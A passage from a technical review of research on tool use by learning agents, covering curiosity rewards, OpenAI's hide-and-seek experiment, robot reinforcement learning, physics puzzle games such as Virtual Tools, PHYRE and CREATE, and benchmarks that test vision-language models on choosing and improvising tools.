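A bonus for prediction error can reward an agent for watching events that are unpredictable but not useful. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. If the agent had to predict every pixel, its error would stay high forever, and so would its bonus for watching the leaves. Their inverse model helps because the agent's actions don't affect the leaves, so the model's features don't need to include them.

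It doesn't help when the agent itself triggers the unpredictable event. The 2018 study added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough training. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent the remote control. Similar events are common in tool tasks. A robot that tips over a box of screws can't predict where each screw will land, so it could keep collecting a bonus by tipping the box again and again.

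One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors, since it can't get better at predicting random noise. The idea dates from 1991, but Pathak and colleagues considered it computationally infeasible in 2017, and researchers are still working on it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a reward of this kind in a grid where half the cells show a new random pattern on every visit.

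### Hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues instead used competition. Their game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. An agent can move, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game of hide-and-seek lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, at each step, each hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the arena gets a penalty of 10. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

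The reward comes at every step after the preparation phase, but it doesn't depend directly on the objects. Tool use can also bring a reward quickly at first, because a hider that happens to drag a box into a seeker's line of sight benefits at once. Both teams learn together, so each faces opponents of roughly equal skill, and a strategy that works for one team gives the other a new problem to solve.

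At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Within another 10 million, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and locking them there. (These round figures add up to somewhat less than the 132.3 million games mentioned earlier, which the researchers measured separately.)

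After about 380 million games, the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. The researchers had expected the previous stage to be the last. The hiders responded by locking all the spare boxes before they built their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this response took 458 million games.

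Agents can ride a box, or "box surf", because the simulation's movement action pushes an agent's body along whether or not its feet are on the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore move both. Some agents also exploited inaccuracies in the physics, and some hiders fled the arena carrying boxes as shields. A real robot could not surf a box this way, but it could in principle build the shelters and use the ramps.

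The results also depended on large training batches and varied environments. Each update normally used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed about as many games, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached the stage of locking away the ramps. With one agent on each side and random walls, all six stages still appeared, but only two appeared when the researchers removed the walls and fixed the number of boxes, their shape and all starting positions.

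Baker and colleagues compared competition with a simpler method, curiosity, which rewards agents for reaching states they have rarely visited. The agents moved boxes a great deal when states were defined only by the boxes' positions, but much less when states included everything the agents observed. The researchers concluded that curiosity needs a person to pick out the interesting quantities, while competition does not. That conclusion is fair but limited, because people had shaped the competitive game too. They gave the agents a single action that attaches the nearest object, so the agents did not have to learn to grasp.

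### Five tests outside the game

To find out what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained on the curiosity reward.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
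| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

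The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had practised building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. The researchers found similar evidence when they repeated the tests with copies of the agents saved at each of the six stages. Agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first on lock and return, which tests memory and navigation. But on the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use had appeared, did about as well as the later ones.

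OpenAI wrote that its agents had a "latent skill" for moving objects precisely but couldn't use it elsewhere after a little further training. The researchers' explanation is that the skills were too entangled with the rest of the game for further training to separate them. The test procedure may also have contributed. Before each test, the researchers reset the network's last layer, which turns internal features into actions, so every agent had to relearn part of how to act. This makes the tests better at detecting useful features than intact skills.

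The agents coped better with changes inside the game. Without further training, the hiders' reward declined only gradually as the number of hiders rose from three to six, or the number of ramps from two to four.

### General ability or a solution to one arena

Researchers disagreed about what the experiment had shown. Danny Lange, then head of AI at the games company Unity, told Quanta Magazine that he saw nothing to stop this kind of tool use from becoming more and more complex. The computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski doubted that the experiment was useful and saw no groundbreaking methods in it. Marc Toussaint, a roboticist, asked whether such work aims to imitate evolution, which fits agents to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems in new situations.

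For the trained agents, the evidence favours the first description. They played hundreds of millions of games, which is more like the history of a species than the experience of one animal, and their skill with boxes helped them little on a new building task. Their behaviour can still count as tool use, because neither Beck's definition nor St. Amant and Horton's requires a user to transfer its skill to other problems. A spider that used a tool in only one way could satisfy both definitions.

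There is more evidence that the training method is general. Baker and colleagues ran it on several other games. When they added food in the middle of the arena, the hiders built their shelters around it. In a game where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to wall it in, but the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with long boxes. Agents trained this way can discover new uses for boxes in many arenas, but these agents needed tens of billions of training steps to do so, and there is little evidence that an agent could apply a discovery from one arena in another.

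### Demonstrations, shaped rewards and easier starting points

Most robot learning doesn't wait for a discovery on this scale, and often uses demonstrations instead. *FlashRFCL* (2026), for example, pairs a sparse reward with recorded demonstrations. A common way to use such recordings is to start the agent near the end of one and move the starting point back as the agent improves. In the example with eight moves, an agent that starts one move from the end succeeds one time in eight.

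Even so, demonstrations may not be enough. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a task in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. The robot had demonstrations, but the researchers still added intermediate rewards and a staged curriculum because exploration rarely reached the final insertion. Demonstrations are also hard to collect for robot hands with several fingers, because the operator's hand differs from the robot's and the operator feels little of what the robot touches. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main method for several skills that use these hands.

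A hand-shaped reward avoids that problem, but it can specify how to use the tool, as ManiSkill's dense reward does for the hooked stick. Another option is to reward changes in the target. *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress* (2025) rewards a real robot for each newly transformed region of an object and adds a further reward when more than 95% of the object has changed. The method needs no demonstrations, and its reward doesn't prescribe a particular motion.

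In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) varied the starting states of simulated episodes. Some episodes began with the gripper far from the object, some with it touching or holding the object, and some with the object almost at its goal. Every task used the same reward, which included credit for approaching the object and moving it towards the goal. Agents learned to succeed from the nearly finished states first and then from earlier ones, and they outperformed methods that used 100 demonstrations. In simulation, they solved three assembly tasks 90% to 95% of the time. Camera-based policies that learned from these agents succeeded on a real robot 85%, 56% and 15% of the time.

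These tasks involve moving one object to a goal, such as a peg into a hole. For the hooked stick, the designer would also need starting states in which the stick touches the cube. If those states included many kinds of contact, both useful and useless, the agent would still have to discover that the hook belongs behind the cube.

The clearest recent result on tools themselves comes from Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*. They trained a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand on thousands of repetitions of one exercise, which was to pick up a random tool-like object, made of a handle and a head, and move it through a series of random positions and orientations. After the grasp, the main reward is

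$$r_{\text{goal}} = \max(d^* - d,\, 0) + B \cdot \mathbb{1}[d < \epsilon],$$

where $d$ is the tool's distance from its current goal and $d^*$ is the smallest distance so far. The first term pays only for new progress, so the robot can't earn it by holding the tool still near the goal. The second pays a large bonus $B$ when the tool comes within $\epsilon$ of the goal, and the robot then gets another goal. Separate terms reward grasping and smooth movement.

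The policy then ran on a real robot in 120 trials with 12 unseen tools, including hammers, brushes and screwdrivers. It followed many of the required motions without further training, though it did worse with thin or heavy tools. In simulation, it matched policies trained on a single tool and a single motion. Those policies did much worse when the motion changed, and worse still when the tool changed.

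In these tests, a video of a person using the tool supplied the sequence of goals. The score was the share of those goals that the robot reached, so a robot could get full marks by moving a hammer along the right path without driving in a nail. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the robot will complete the job. The policy learned from reward how to grip and turn a hammer, but the person in the video had already worked out what to do with it.

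## Predicting what a tool will do: puzzle games in which a tool is placed

If the robot in *SimToolReal* had to work out for itself where to move a hammer, it would need to predict what the hammer would do to the things it hit. Researchers test this kind of prediction with puzzle games in which the player chooses an object and a position for it, then watches what happens, without ever holding anything.

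Failures are easier to interpret in a placement game because the player doesn't have to grip the tool. The main ways to fail are choosing the wrong object and putting it in the wrong place. When a real arm fails to drag in a cube with a hooked stick, the stick may have slipped, the distance estimate from the camera may have been wrong, or the policy may not have learned what hooks do. Handling a tool can also hide knowledge, as it may have done for the chimpanzees that did worse on a trap task when they had to use a tool.

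The drawback is that the player has no body. An anvil is as easy to place as a twig, so these games can't show whether an agent could lift or turn the object it has chosen. The player also loses control of the tool as soon as the physics simulation starts, so Colbourne and colleagues' strict notion of tooling, which excludes throwing and dropping, would exclude these games too.

### Virtual Tools

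*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) introduced a game called Virtual Tools to compare people with machines. Each level is a flat scene containing a red object and a green goal area. On each attempt, the player places only one of three unfamiliar shapes, and then the physics simulation starts. If the red object misses the goal, the player can reset the scene and try again.

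In a level called Falling (A), the player has to get the red ball out of a container and onto the ground. The player can drop a tool on the container to try to knock it over, or put a tool underneath it, which tips the ball out more reliably. Other levels require the player to launch a ball, block it, or prop up a platform so that the ball can roll across.

Allen and colleagues recruited 94 people online and gave each 14 of the game's first 20 levels. On average, people solved 81% of the levels and made 4.5 attempts at each. More than two thirds of them failed to solve the hardest level, while everyone solved the easiest.

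People seem to have predicted outcomes before they had any feedback. Twelve of the levels form six pairs, and the levels in each pair differ only in a small detail of the scene or the goal. In four pairs, Allen and colleagues could tell which level a person was playing from that person's first placement. A player who began with a random guess and learned only from the results would have started both levels the same way.

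### Sample, simulate, update

Allen and colleagues built a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update" to explain how people solve the levels in so few attempts.

1. The model picks a movable object in the scene, such as the container. It then picks one of the three tools at random and a position above or below the object, no more than slightly outside the object's width. This is its *object-based prior*, a starting assumption that a useful tool has to affect something that can move.
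2. It simulates this placement four times in a physics engine, adding random noise to the direction and strength of the forces in collisions. The noise is there because people's own predictions about collisions are imprecise.
3. It scores the placement by how much closer the red object gets to the goal than it would without a tool.
4. If the average score is high enough, the model makes the move in the actual game. If it has considered five placements and none is good enough, it makes the best move it has found.
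5. It learns from both simulated and real attempts, shifting its later proposals towards the tools and positions that scored well. Now and then it draws a proposal from the original prior instead, so that it doesn't get stuck on one idea.

The score, or reward, is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\bar d}{d_0},$$

where $d_0$ is the closest the red object comes to the goal without a tool, and $\bar d$ is the closest it comes with the tool, averaged over the four simulations. Suppose the ball stops 100 units from the goal when the player does nothing. If a tool brings it to within 0, 20, 40 and 60 units in the four simulations, the average is 30 and the reward is $1 - 30/100 = 0.7$. A tool that lands in an empty corner leaves the distance at 100 and earns 0, while one that stops the ball at 150 units earns −0.5.

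The reward therefore measures how much difference the tool made. The model gets no reward when a ball stops just short of the goal if it would have stopped there without the tool.

### How well the model matched people

The model needed an average of 4.24 attempts per level, compared with 4.48 for people. The same levels tended to be hard for both. Across the 20 levels, the correlation between the model's and people's success rates was 0.86, and the correlation for number of attempts was 0.71.

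Removing any of the three components made the match significantly worse. Without the prior, the model searched in the wrong places. Without simulation, it tried moves that could not work, and without updating, it did not concentrate its search on promising moves.

Allen and colleagues also replaced the updating step with learning about physics, in which the model used its observations to estimate how heavy, slippery or bouncy the objects were. This version did about as well as the one with no updating. They also found no sign that people were learning the game's physics, perhaps because more precise knowledge would have helped little in this game.

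On Falling (A), the model often tried placing a tool under the container and solved the level quickly, while many people kept trying to knock the container over from above. The model's prior allows positions both above and below an object, but people seem to have expectations about what to do with a container, and these slowed them down on this level.

A second experiment used ten new levels, including six of new types, which involved actions such as balancing, breaking things and clearing a ball's path. Allen and colleagues tested 50 new people and left the model's settings unchanged. The model's success rates matched people's even more closely, with a correlation of 0.95. But removing the updating step made no statistically reliable difference this time, so the evidence for that component is weaker than for the other two.

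### A network trained on 4,500 levels

Allen and colleagues compared their model with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The network had no simulator and trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels. On each test level, it adjusted its proposals in the same way as the main model, but it solved levels barely more often than random placement did.

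Allen and colleagues concluded that playing such games will probably require some model of how the world works. The comparison supports this, but it favors the main model. Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* that this model runs the game's own physics engine with noise added. It started with nearly correct physics, while the network had to learn from experience what happens when objects collide. The result shows how valuable a good simulator is, but it doesn't show whether a network could learn to simulate the physics well.

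The same applies to the ten new levels. A physics engine applies the same collision rules to any arrangement of objects, so it can handle new combinations without having learned anything about them. The model's success on new levels is good evidence about how people might solve them, but it doesn't show that a trained policy would acquire the same flexibility. Melnik and colleagues found that by the end of 2023, nobody had proposed a machine-learning solution to the original game.

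### Two levels that defeat the simulator

Allen and colleagues built two more levels to show where their model fails. One level has a hole that exactly fits one of the three tools. They say many people quickly notice the match and guess that it matters, but the model solves the level only 10% of the time. It can compare a tool with a hole only by simulating the tool in that position, and its prior rarely leads it to run that simulation.

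In the other level, the player has to catapult an object over a barrier to hit a ball on the far side. The catapult is finicky, and most shots don't clear the barrier. Another ball, on the near side, is easy to knock towards the goal, but this doesn't solve the level. The model succeeds only 8% of the time.

This happens because of the reward. Suppose knocking the near ball always brings it from 100 units away to 60, for a reward of 0.4, and one catapult shot in twenty clears the barrier. The chance that all four simulations of a shot fail is $0.95^4$, or about 81%, so the model will usually give the correct plan a reward of 0. Its updates then steer it towards the near ball. A player who worked backwards from the goal would first try just to get something over the barrier, but the model can only plan forwards.

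In both levels, the model could have predicted the right move's effects reasonably well if it had simulated that move often enough. It failed because it didn't search long enough in the right place. Even in a game with no grasping, accurate prediction is not enough to solve a level.

### PHYRE

PHYRE, another set of puzzles from 2019, leaves out the choice of tool. The player adds one or two red balls to a scene, choosing their size and position, to make two other objects touch. The puzzles come from 25 templates with 100 variations each, so experimenters can test an agent on new variations of familiar templates or on new templates. An agent that solves every puzzle on its first attempt scores 100%, and one that always needs ten attempts scores about 50%. For the one-ball version, Melnik and colleagues' survey lists scores of 77% on familiar templates and 37% on new ones for a deep Q-network,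 and 86% and 56% for the best later methods.

### CREATE

Virtual Tools and PHYRE mostly vary the puzzle, whereas *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) varies the tools. Its Chain REAction Tool Environment (CREATE) was inspired by *The Incredible Machine*, a computer game about building elaborate contraptions. CREATE has 12 tasks and 2,111 tools, including ramps, trampolines, see-saws, conveyor belts, funnels, cannons, fans and buckets. Tools of the same kind differ in properties such as angle, size, friction and bounciness.

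In the Push task, a blue ball falls into the scene, and the agent has to direct it into a red ball so that the red ball reaches a star. The agent can place up to 30 tools per episode, and it places them while the balls are moving. It earns 10 points for achieving the goal and smaller rewards along the way, such as 1 point for getting the red ball to move.

A conventional policy has a fixed list of actions, one for each tool. If somebody replaces ramp number 12 with a fan, the policy still treats the fan as that ramp. To solve this, Jain and colleagues gave the policy a description of each tool as a *vector*, a list of 128 numbers. A network learns each vector from observations of what the tool does.

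1. Before the task begins, a script launches a probe ball at the tool from many positions and angles and at many speeds. It records 1,024 short tracks of the ball's movement. A cannon, for example, catches the ball and fires it out in a fixed direction.
2. An encoder network processes all the tracks and combines them into a single vector for the tool.
3. A decoder network receives this vector, the starting point of one track and a short code for that track. It has to reconstruct the rest of the track.
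4. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstructions more accurate.

All 1,024 tracks share the tool's vector, so the vector is most useful when it stores what the tracks have in common, which is how the tool changes a ball's path. The networks never receive the tool's name or purpose, yet when Jain and colleagues plotted the vectors of tools absent from training, tools of the same kind clustered together. A simpler encoder that processed each track separately and then averaged the results produced less orderly clusters and worse policies.

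### Choosing a tool by its vector

During the task, the policy gives every available tool a score, $f(c_i, s)$, based on the tool's vector $c_i$ and the current scene $s$. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(c_i,\, s)}}{\sum_j e^{f(c_j,\, s)}}.$$

If a ramp scores 2, a trampoline 1 and a bucket 0, the policy chooses them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. To add a fan, the experimenter launches probe balls at it, computes its vector and puts it on the list. The policy can then score the fan without further training.

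A separate part of the policy chooses where to put the tool. In the main version, it bases the position only on the scene, not on which tool the policy has picked. Success rates barely changed when Jain and colleagues gave it that information too, even though a ramp and a cannon rarely belong in the same place. Perhaps the policy learns to choose a good position and then tends to pick tools that work there. In any case, success in these tasks depends more on choosing a suitable tool than on fitting the position to the tool.

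To keep the policy from relying on the same few tools, Jain and colleagues gave it a different random selection in each episode and rewarded it for varying its choices. When they made all the training tools available in every episode, the policy did better in training but worse with new tools.

### What happens as the tools grow stranger

In the main tests, every tool differed by at least 15 degrees in angle from the most similar training tool. The policies still did well on most of the 12 tasks. Their mistakes included putting tools slightly out of place and getting the direction of a conveyor belt wrong.

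Jain and colleagues then made the test tools less familiar in three ways. They increased the difference in angle between test and training tools, the distance between their vectors, and the proportion of unseen tools on offer. Performance fell gradually in each case. For these tests, they had trained the encoder on all the tools, so the decline reflects only the policy's difficulty in using unfamiliar vectors. Leaving the test tools out of the encoder's training would probably have changed the results little, because in a separate comparison an encoder that had already trained on them brought almost no benefit.

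In a harder test, the policies trained with ramps, trampolines, balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, then had to use triangles, levers, fans, conveyor belts and funnels, none of which they had seen in training. Their performance dropped more from training to testing, but they still achieved what Jain and colleagues call reasonable success on three tasks. This is possible because the vectors describe a tool's effects, so a fan and a ramp can have similar vectors if they bend a ball's path in a similar way, even though they look different.

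This doesn't always work. Jain and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a task in which an agent stacks blocks of various shapes into a tower. The policies did poorly with new kinds of shape, possibly because they had trained with too few kinds.

The unseen tools in these tests had never appeared in the task, but the agent had information from 1,024 launches at each one. Collecting the same information for all 2,111 tools would take more than two million launches. The policies for CREATE also trained for 60 million steps. On Push, a policy trained from scratch with a new set of tools needed about 3 million steps to do as well as the existing policy did immediately. The method is therefore worthwhile mainly when the available tools change often.

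### Learning from five launches

Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, tried to reduce the number of launches to between five and nine per tool. (They put the number in the earlier work at 45, which conflicts with the 1,024 that Jain and colleagues report.)

Their encoder learns from comparisons between launches. It pulls the representations of similar tracks closer together, and it has to guess which tool produced each track. They also added invented tools during the policy's training, by mixing the vectors of two real ones:

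$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \lambda \mu_i + (1 - \lambda)\mu_j.$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, for example, the tool might be 70% ramp and 30% trampoline. The table shows how often each method got the ball to the goal using unseen tools.

| Task | Jain and colleagues' method, 5 launches | New method, 5 launches | Jain and colleagues' method, 9 launches | New method, 9 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 3% | 23% | 5% | 21% |
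| Navigate | 2% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The new method is clearly better, but it still fails more than three quarters of the time on its best task. On Push, most of the improvement comes from the invented tools. Without them, the success rate with five launches falls from 23% to 7%, whereas removing either of the encoder's new training goals lowers it only to 19% or 21%. Four extra launches per tool didn't help on Push. Much of the problem therefore seems to be the policy, which learns to respond to the exact vectors of its training tools and performs poorly on vectors in between.

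### Simulating the outcome or describing the tool

CREATE's policies coped with new tools, while the deep Q-network failed on new levels of Virtual Tools. This doesn't show that learned descriptions work better than the network, because the two experiments tested different things. CREATE's policies had already practised the same task with other tools, whereas the network met new arrangements of objects that could require a completely different idea. PHYRE's drop from 77% to 37% on new templates also suggests that new arrangements are harder for a trained network than new tools.

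A simulator can deal with both kinds if it has the shapes and positions of all the objects and roughly correct physics. It can predict the effect of a shape that nobody has launched a ball at. This is also why roboticists run simulations to check whether a real object has the right shape for a job. But a simulator has to work through many possible moves when choosing one, and Allen and colleagues' two constructed levels show how badly this search can perform when it starts in the wrong place.

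A learned vector makes choosing a tool quick, because the policy only has to compute a score for each one. But the vector can contain only what the observations revealed. In one level of Virtual Tools, the player must prop up a platform. A vector based on how balls bounce off a block might well leave out whether the block could hold up a platform, since no probe ball tests that. Someone has to decide in advance which effects to observe, and that requires some idea of what the tool will be for.

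A third approach is to record what objects do during the task itself. Cătărău-Cotutiu, Mondragón and Alonso (2025), in *A representational framework for learning and encoding structurally enriched trajectories*, store episodes of CREATE as a network of objects, interactions and affordances. If a ball goes straight to the goal in one episode and into a bucket in another, both episodes link to the same ball. They report better learning, including on tasks with sparse rewards. This memory could help an agent reuse an object in a new role, but only if the agent has encountered the object before.

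The two main approaches could also be combined, with a learned scoring function suggesting a few promising tools and positions and a simulator checking them. Allen and colleagues built a model that already works this way, but its suggestions come from a simple rule about movable objects. They left open how a player might learn to make better suggestions from experience.

### Vision-language models as players

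A vision-language model has already learned from a great deal of text about levers, ramps and falling objects, so it might not need either kind of training. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 such models on 1,000 PHYRE puzzles. To make the task easier, it divided each scene into 25 cells and offered five sizes of ball, leaving 125 possible moves. After each failure, the model received a picture of what had happened and could try again.

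The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 2.9% of the puzzles on its first attempt and 23.1% within ten attempts. A player that made random moves solved 7.6% within ten. Several models did little better than the random player, and a few did worse.

These scores make the models look weaker than they were, because the grid seems to have made some puzzles impossible. Over five rounds of ten attempts, the random player solved 22.7% of the puzzles. If every puzzle had at least one winning move among the 125, random choice should have solved at least

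$$1 - \left(\tfrac{124}{125}\right)^{50} \approx 33\%.$$

If the random player chose evenly among the moves, probably more than a quarter of the puzzles had no solution on the grid. In the same number of attempts, o3 solved 33.5% of the puzzles, which may be half or more of those that could be solved.

Xu and colleagues also asked the models to predict the result of their move before making it, which might have helped if the models could simulate the scene usefully. It helped some models, such as Claude 4.0 Opus, whose success rate within ten attempts rose from 7.2% to 13.3%, but most did worse, and o3 slipped to 21.4%. In another of the suite's environments, they found that a model could describe the right movement and still not produce the commands for it. They conclude that the models' grasp of physics was largely descriptive.

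Results are similar for *The Incredible Machine 2*, the sequel to the game that inspired CREATE. In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026) had five models play it with a mouse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini scored 78% and 75% on questions about the properties and states of objects, and they often made sensible plans. But they scored only 6% and 8% on basic manipulations such as placing or turning an object, because they tended to click in the wrong place. No model solved any of the six complete puzzles. Triebel and colleagues designed these to be solvable without trial and error, but didn't test them on people.

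GPT-5.5 showed the same gap between planning and acting in Maurya and colleagues' robot tasks. But in the puzzle game, part of the gap has little to do with tools. If a model correctly predicts that a ramp will work under the ball but places it two centimetres to the left, it has misjudged only the coordinates. Removing the robot's hand was meant to isolate prediction, but these models also had trouble controlling the mouse.

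The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can locate objects much more precisely. Elmoghany and colleagues asked models to draw a box around a tool in an image, and measured how well it matched the correct box on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.891, far above the other models tested. A model this precise should misplace fewer parts because of inaccurate coordinates. But outlining a tool already in the image doesn't test whether a model can choose an empty spot for one, which depends on what will happen next.

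Practice in a simulator may not be enough to teach the missing physics. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained vision-language models by reinforcement learning in a simulated environment. The models improved at the task they practised but didn't reliably improve at related tasks, even when those tasks looked similar and followed the same physical principles. Models that learned without interacting with the environment had the same limitation.

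A language model could also use a simulator instead of learning the physics. *PhysMent* (2026) takes this approach to physics problems, giving the model 26 software functions for running experiments and taking measurements. In a game like Virtual Tools, such a model could test a placement before committing to it, as Allen and colleagues' model does. It might also detect that one of the tools exactly fits the hole, and try the move that their model usually misses.

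## Judging which object can do the job

A player of Virtual Tools chooses among three shapes, few enough to try all of them in simulation. A robot in a kitchen may see dozens of objects, and it needs a way to tell which are worth trying.

Most work on this problem starts from the affordance, an idea that the psychologist James Gibson set out in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). *GROW²* (Deng, Liu and Hsu, 2026) splits a tool's affordance into a relation between the hand and the tool, which makes grasping possible, and a relation between the tool and the target, which lets the tool do its work. A three-metre pole may be long enough to reach a distant cube but too thick for a small gripper to hold.

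### A record of effects

An early example of a robot learning how objects, actions and effects go together is Alexander Stoytchev's *Behavior-Grounded Representation of Tool Affordances* (2005). The robot had sticks of various shapes and a fixed set of movements, and it recorded what each stick did to the target under each movement. Such a record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Tool | Push forward | Pull back | Sweep left |
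|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stick | Puck moves 10 cm away | No effect | Puck moves 12 cm left |
| L-shaped stick | Puck moves 10 cm away | Puck moves 15 cm closer | Puck moves 12 cm left |

A robot that wants the puck closer searches the record for that effect, and finds the L-shaped stick and the pull. If the outcomes vary from trial to trial, it can choose the object $o$ and action $a$ that most often produced the effect $e$ it wants:

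$$(o^*, a^*) = \arg\max_{o,\,a} P(e \mid o, a).$$

The record doesn't include what a stick is for, so the robot would pull with an umbrella as readily as with a rake if both had worked. But the record has no entry for an object the robot has never tried, even one that differs from a familiar stick by a few centimetres.

To judge a new object, a model has to predict the effect of using it from features such as shape, and learning to do this takes many examples. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* lists three earlier systems that trained on 600, 10,000 and 18,000 computer-generated tools, built by joining simple parts into X, L and T shapes. For another system, in 2017, Abelha and Guerin took 5,000 object models from the web, tested them in simulation at jobs such as cutting and hammering, and fitted a function that predicts how well a new object would do.

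### Functional fixedness

A vision-language model could make the same judgement without any trials, but most of what it has learned about objects concerns their ordinary uses. *Functional fixedness* is the tendency to see only an object's usual purpose, so that someone with a loose screw and no screwdriver doesn't think to tighten it with a coin.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (*CreativityBench*, 2026) used text alone to test ten language models on unusual uses of objects. They built a database of about 4,000 objects that lists each object's parts, the physical attributes of each part, and what those attributes make possible. For example, a key has a rigid, sharp tip that can pry or cut open a sealed box. They generated 14,000 tasks from the database, so a correct answer has to include the right part and attribute as well as the right object.

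The models often chose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the part or attribute that would do the job. They did much worse on rare uses than on common ones, a pattern that resembles functional fixedness. Stronger general reasoning didn't reliably help. Models from the GPT-5 family found fewer new uses than the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

In a preliminary experiment, Qian and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to list the available objects, break them into parts, and work out each part's properties before answering. On 100 problems, its score for physical accuracy rose only from 3.44 to 3.54 out of 5, and its answers became less creative. GPT-5.2 scored the answers, so small differences like this one don't mean much.

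### PhysToolBench

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) tests how well models choose objects from pictures. Each of its roughly 1,000 questions pairs a task with an image of numbered objects, and the model must give the numbers of the objects it needs or answer "none". Under the instructions, only the objects in the image are available.

- *Easy* questions include a tool made for the job, such as a kitchen knife for cutting vegetables.
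- *Attribute* questions offer several similar tools, only one of which has the required property. A cast-iron skillet, for instance, can stand high heat.
- *Combination* questions need more than one object, such as a remote control and its batteries.
- *Damaged-tool* questions include the usual tool in a state that makes it useless, such as a cracked plunger.
- *Hard* questions offer no standard tool, so the model has to improvise, for example by using a coin to tighten a flat-head screw.

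Zhang and colleagues tested 32 models and five people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best and worst of the five people and for some of the models.

| | Easy | Attributes | Combinations | Damaged | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 96 | 94 | 91 | 94 | 89 | 93 |
| Worst person | 92 | 88 | 85 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 64 | 50 | 37 | 46 | 62 |
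| o3 | 93 | 67 | 47 | 23 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 71 | 48 | 36 | 44 | 61 |
| GLM-4.5V | 90 | 65 | 37 | 16 | 35 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 36 | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 74 | 46 | 30 | 52 | 40 | 52 |
| Prismatic-7B | 7 | 4 | 1 | 56 | 1 | 13 |

o3 did as well as people on the easy questions. Its score roughly halved on the hard ones, while the best person's score fell by seven points. In one example, none of the leading models identified a flat-head screwdriver of the right size as a tool that would also turn a Phillips screw.

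Most models scored even lower on questions about damaged tools. Functional fixedness may contribute here too, because a model that recognises a plunger and links it to its usual use may not account for the damage. People answered at least 90% of these questions correctly, so the damage was probably clear enough to see, even though an image generator made about 90% of the pictures.

Prismatic-7B scored highest on damaged tools but failed almost everything else. Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to answer "none" whatever the question. Given its score, "none" must be the right answer to roughly half of the damaged-tool questions or more, and a model that always answered "none" would have beaten GPT-5 on them. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat GPT-5 on damaged tools but did worse on the easy questions, where "none" is never right. They may have been better at noticing damage, or just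 more inclined to answer "none".

Zhang and colleagues improved the models' scores by having them call an object detector, examine a cropped picture of each object, and combine the results with their initial assessment of the scene. GPT-5 rose from 37% to 55% on the damaged tools, and GPT-4o from 36% to 46%. So in a fair number of cases the models could already account for such damage but had failed to detect it. Even so, 55% is slightly below what Prismatic-7B scored by answering "none".

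The four models that Zhang and colleagues took from vision-language-action robot controllers did worst, scoring between 5% and 16% overall. All four had at most seven billion parameters, and scores rose with size across the open models. Extra training on robot data didn't help RoboBrain-2. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored slightly below the general model it was adapted from, and its seven-billion-parameter version scored about six points below.

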